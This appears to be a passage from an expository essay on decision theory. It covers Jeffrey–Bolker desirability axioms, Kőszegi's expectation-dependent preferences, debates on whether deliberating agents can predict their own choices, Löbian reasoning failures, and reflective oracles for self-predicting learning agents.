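Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that an agent's preferences fit the desirability formula if they are complete, transitive and continuous, and meet two further conditions. (The propositions must also be divisible without end, which irrelevant coin tosses can ensure.)

1. Averaging: if p and q cannot both be true, then p ≽ q exactly when p ≽ (p or q) ≽ q. A proposition is never better or worse than all the ways it could be true.
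2. Impartiality: suppose p and q cannot both be true and are equally desirable. Take some r that excludes both and is more desirable or less desirable than they are. If "p or r" is as desirable as "q or r", the same must hold for every other such r.

The impartiality axiom tests whether two propositions are equally probable. If p and q are each worth 1 and r is worth 3, the value of "p or r" is closer to 3 the less probable p is. So "p or r" and "q or r" are equally good only if p and q are equally probable, and changing r does not affect whether they are. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom has little appeal of its own: "The axiom is there because we need it."

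Averaging plays the role that independence plays in the older theory, but it is weaker and does not directly forbid the Allais choices. Whether it permits them depends on how the outcomes are described. If winning nothing is equally desirable after 1B and after 2B, the desirability formula leads to the same contradiction as before. Jeffrey agreed with Savage that the Allais choices reveal an error of judgement. The framework allows the two losses to be safely described as different, but it does not determine whether they are.

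Abram Demski tried to justify the axioms by showing that anyone who violates them loses money. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a bookie trades propositions with an agent for small fees and then tests which are true. Suppose the agent likes p at least as much as q, but violates averaging by liking "p or q" better than p and better than q. The agent starts with p, and the bookie sells it "p or q". Whichever turns out true, the agent would have done better to keep p. If the agent instead likes "p or q" less than p and less than q, it starts with "p or q" and the bookie charges it a fee to switch to q. If it had kept "p or q", it would have ended up with either q or p, which it likes at least as much as q, without paying the fee.

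Demski uses such arguments to derive averaging, the laws of probability and expected utility. The derivation needs fewer assumptions about the structure of the propositions, though the numbers may include infinitesimals. But it requires a bookie who can swap "I refused and lost" for any other proposition on request. Demski calls the money and contracts "totally imaginary objects" and leaves readers to judge whether such hypothetical trades are compelling. They may not be compelling to anyone who abandoned Savage's theory to avoid ranking impossible acts.

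One drawback of the framework is that preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose an agent cares only about winning or losing a game. The two rows below describe very different states of mind.

| | Probability of winning | Desirability of winning | Probability of losing | Desirability of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | −2 |
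| Optimist | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | −3 |

If a proposition covers a share s of the winning cases and a share t of the losing ones, its desirability is 1.2(s − t)/(0.4s + 0.6t) for the pessimist and 1.2(s − t)/(0.6s + 0.4t) for the optimist. Both rise as s grows relative to t, so the two agents rank every proposition in the same order. An observer who sees only their preferences therefore cannot tell the pessimist, who doubts they will win but would love to, from the optimist, who expects to win and would hate to lose.

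Nobody announces how likely an agent is to remember a refusal or dwell on it, so a mild dislike of likely regret may look the same as a strong dislike of unlikely regret. This is less of a problem for the Allais gambles themselves, where the organiser announces the odds and we can assume the agent believes them.

The philosopher James Joyce restored uniqueness by adding conditions on which propositions the agent finds more likely, and Bradley did so by adding conditional propositions to the things the agent ranks. Preferences without upper or lower bounds also suffice. Koch and colleagues instead include oracle policies so that preferences will determine the utility function. The impossible options in the older theories supplied information that an agent's preferences among possible things do not contain.

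### When the best choice depends on the expected one

An agent that has beliefs about its own choice can care about those beliefs. For example, if it must choose X or Y, its utility might depend on which one it expected to choose.

| | Chooses X | Chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected X | 10 | 3 |
| Expected Y | 4 | 8 |

An agent does best to choose whichever of X and Y it expected, so both plans are stable, and which option it prefers depends on what it expected. These numbers are made up, but they have the structure of an example in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (2009), by the economist Botond Kőszegi. He calls a plan a personal equilibrium if each choice is best given the agent's expectations and those expectations are correct.

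The agent in the table would be better off expecting and choosing X, but if it already expects Y, switching to X gives it 4 instead of 8. In Kőszegi's model, the agent forms its expectation before it chooses and cannot undo it. A person who is pessimistic about life may become too listless to study or exercise, and so end up with the kind of life they expected.

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) applies the idea to people who judge what they get against what they expected. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $60 to a shopper, who compares the result with her expectations for shoes and for money separately, and counts a loss twice as heavily as a gain. If she expected to buy at price p, buying is worth 60 − p. Leaving without the shoes is worth p − 120, because she counts the money she keeps as a gain of p and the missing shoes as a loss of twice 60, so she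 buys at any price up to $90. If she expected not to buy, leaving is worth 0 and buying is worth 120 − 3p, so she leaves at any price above $40. Between $40 and $90, she does whatever she expected to do. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people in this position can settle on the plan they like best among those they would carry out if they expected to. Kőszegi finds this plausible in many settings, but less so for someone stuck with a gloomy outlook on life.

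Sometimes the best plan is not stable. In another of Kőszegi's examples, a diner gets a payoff of 2 from expecting and eating a light meal and 1 from expecting and eating a rich one. But if she expects a light meal and then eats a rich one, she gets 3. She can foresee that she would do this, so she cannot expect the light meal, and she ends up expecting and eating the rich one for a payoff of 1. Her preferences do not change between planning and eating. Like the player whom Omega asks for $100, she would do better if she were the kind of agent that keeps to its plan, but her payoff depends on her own prediction rather than Omega's.

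Expectations can also make a choice depend on options the agent does not take. Kőszegi describes an athlete recovering from knee surgery, with the following utilities.

| | Uses a trainer | Trains hard alone | Does not train | Trains half-heartedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a trainer | 12 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Expected to train hard | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Expected not to train | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
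| Expected a half-hearted effort | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

If the agent can train hard, train half-heartedly or not train, her only stable plan is not to train. When she expects to train hard, she prefers to train half-heartedly, and when she expects to train half-heartedly, she prefers not to train. If the half-hearted option is replaced with using a trainer, not training is no longer stable, because when she expects not to train, she prefers to use the trainer. Her only stable plan is then to train hard alone. She never uses the trainer, but having that option changes her choice from not training to training hard.

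The choice depends on the menu even though the utility function contains no label for the menu. This is therefore a better explanation than one that assigns a separate utility to every option in every menu, which can fit any behaviour. Kőszegi also proves that an agent's behaviour in the model can differ from ordinary expected utility maximisation only if the agent has self-fulfilling expectations of unequal value, is inconsistent over time, or cares about receiving information for its own sake.

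Someone who wants to learn a result early may still prefer no information to partial information. Suppose a job seeker is equally likely to get a great job, a mediocre one or a bad one, and would be especially hurt by getting the bad job after hoping for the great one. With Kőszegi's numbers, learning the result early is worth 3 more to her than waiting. But learning only whether she got the mediocre job is worth 1 less than waiting, because two times in three she would then know only that she got either the great job or the bad one.

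In this theory, the agent maximises expected utility for any fixed expectation, so the independence axiom holds within each row of a table. The axiom does not connect choices from different rows, and a change in the options can move the agent to another row. The theory also has the old problem of impossible outcomes. The 3 and the 4 in the table for X and Y are the utilities of doing what the agent was certain it would not do, which never happens in a personal equilibrium. Kőszegi acknowledges that choices alone are not a foundation for the preferences in the model.

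Forgetting is only an analogy here, since these expectations come before the choice and memories come after it. But erasing the expectations would have a similar effect. If, just before choosing, the athlete forgot what she had expected, the same row of utilities would apply whatever she had expected, and she would again have the same ranking for every menu.

In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti studied the version with several players, which they called psychological games. In these games, a player's payoff can depend on what the players believe as well as what they do. For example, a diner may tip only to avoid disappointing a waiter who expects it. Tipping is then stable if the waiter expects a tip and the diner knows it, and not tipping is stable if neither expects one.

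### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Kőszegi's agents know what they will choose, but philosophers dispute whether people who are still deciding can even assign probabilities to their own choices. This matters for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which gives every act a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi objected that nobody can sensibly interpret these probabilities. Wolfgang Spohn had reached a similar view in 1977.

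In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) bases the objection on bets. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $24,000 to gamble 1B, and a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $1 if the agent takes the $24,000. The agent can buy the ticket and then take the money, so it should pay any price up to $1. If betting prices measure belief, the agent is certain that it will take the money. But then it no longer regards 1B as a real possibility and has only one option left. The same argument applies to every decision with a best option, so principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi concludes that agents should not have probabilities for their present options. He calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" if the agent cannot bet on them, though he does not call them contradictory.

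Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, had already questioned inferring beliefs from bets. An agent betting on its own act buys the ticket for what it will gain from the ticket and the act together, so the price it will pay does not measure how likely it thinks the act is. He concludes that betting prices and probabilities can differ. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebutting many of the main arguments on Levi's side and suggesting theoretical uses for the disputed probabilities. A reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepts some of these criticisms but holds that Hájek missed the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it.

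*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that much of the disagreement may be about words. For the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a degree of belief is a disposition to accept bets. A bet on one's present act only adds a reward for performing it, so the act cannot have a probability in Ramsey's sense. Joyce counts intentions as a kind of belief and therefore assigns the act a probability. But Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, and Liu and Price regard this as the substance of Levi's view.

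Liu and Price add that Ramsey's bets do make sense when they concern the agent's act on another occasion, including a past occasion that the agent has forgotten. On this account, the absent-minded driver may assign a probability to continuing at the other junction while he decides what to do at this one. Kőszegi's model is similarly acceptable, because an earlier self forms the expectation and a later self makes the choice.

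Within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the dispute seems to matter less than it first appears. The desirability of an act depends on the probabilities of its results given that act, so an agent can compare two acts without knowing how likely it is to perform either. The exception is an act with probability zero. Probabilities conditional on that act are undefined, and austerity removes the act from the ranking. An agent that knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $24,000 therefore has no desirability for 1B and cannot say that 1B would have been worse.

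### Proofs about oneself

A logical version of this difficulty affects agents that reason by proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, includes it among the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot model the world completely, and any model it does have must include something that behaves like the agent.

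In the simplest example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of the form "if I take this bill, I get that much". The program then takes the bill with the larger proven amount. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent can go wrong as follows.

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. Its program then makes it take the $5.
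2. Since it takes the $5, the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this by examining its own program.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

If the search reaches this proof first, the agent takes the $5, and every statement it proved is true. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, Ramsey read "If I do p, q will result" the same way, as "Either not-p or q". This reading is harmless as long as the agent can't find out whether it will do p. But the agent with the two bills can establish that it will not take the $10, and then "either I don't take the $10 or I get $0" is true whatever the $10 is worth.

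One safeguard is to make the agent take any action that it can prove it will not take. If its reasoning is consistent, it can then never prove that it will not take a given action. Another safeguard is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that no action has probability zero, but this is a poor idea if one of the actions is disastrous.

A different approach uses probability instead of proof. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) is about whether a free agent might sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about it, and even if it does not choose at random. If an agent learns the prediction and does the opposite, for example, no definite prediction of its choice can be right. Benja Fallenstein, who had earlier argued for choosing among lookup tables, found a way around such cases with colleagues in 2015, using a device called a reflective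 oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself query the oracle, even about its own output. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can follow these rules for all such programs at once, using a fixed-point argument like the one that shows every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

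The oracle makes consistent self-prediction possible, which neither logic nor a definite forecast could guarantee. It does not determine what would follow from an act the agent has no chance of performing, so an agent that uses the oracle still needs a rule for judging the acts it rejects.

### Learners that predict their own actions

Recent work builds learning agents on this device. Agents that learn about each other by updating probabilities will come to predict each other well if each starts by giving some probability to what the others actually do. This condition is hard to meet, a difficulty called the grain of truth problem, because an agent clever enough to respond optimally to every opponent it considers possible is often not one that its opponents consider possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves the problem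 with a class of strategies that use a reflective oracle. Some of these strategies learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium even when the players do not initially know the game's rules. The same methods produce an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. All of this is limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be able to signal that it has.

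In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further and remove the line between agent and environment. In most theories of learning agents, the agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions. Their agent also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that contains the agent along with everything else, so the agent learns about itself the same way it learns about the world. The agent's actions can then be evidence about other agents.

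The difference shows in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's move as fixed will defect, since defecting gives it more whatever the copy does. An agent that gives probability m to its copy making the same move expects 3m from cooperating and 5 − 4m from defecting, so it cooperates if m is above 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues do not have to specify m, because their agents favour hypotheses that a short program can describe, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent always starts out expecting some connection between its own policy and its surroundings.

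Meulemans and colleagues also define new kinds of equilibrium for agents that reason this way, and prove that their agents approach one of these kinds in repeated play if they start with a grain of truth. A version with a reflective oracle and a prior over all computable universes meets that condition. Nobody could build these ideal agents, but Meulemans and colleagues note that current AI systems based on foundation models also predict actions and observations together, and offer the theory as a model of those systems.

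In the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty problems, an agent that includes itself in its model of the world would count its present choice as evidence about what it does in the same situation elsewhere. The driver would then no longer assume, when planning, that he has no influence over the other junction, but this does not settle whether such evidence is a reason to act. Beauty pays too much for her ticket if she reasons evidentially and also believes tails is twice as likely as heads.

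The link to a remembered refusal is again only an analogy. These agents pursue reward, and they use knowledge of their past actions as evidence about what will happen next. Such an agent could predict that after losing gamble 1B it would remember refusing the certain $24,000, but this would lead it to prefer 1A only if the memory lowered its reward.
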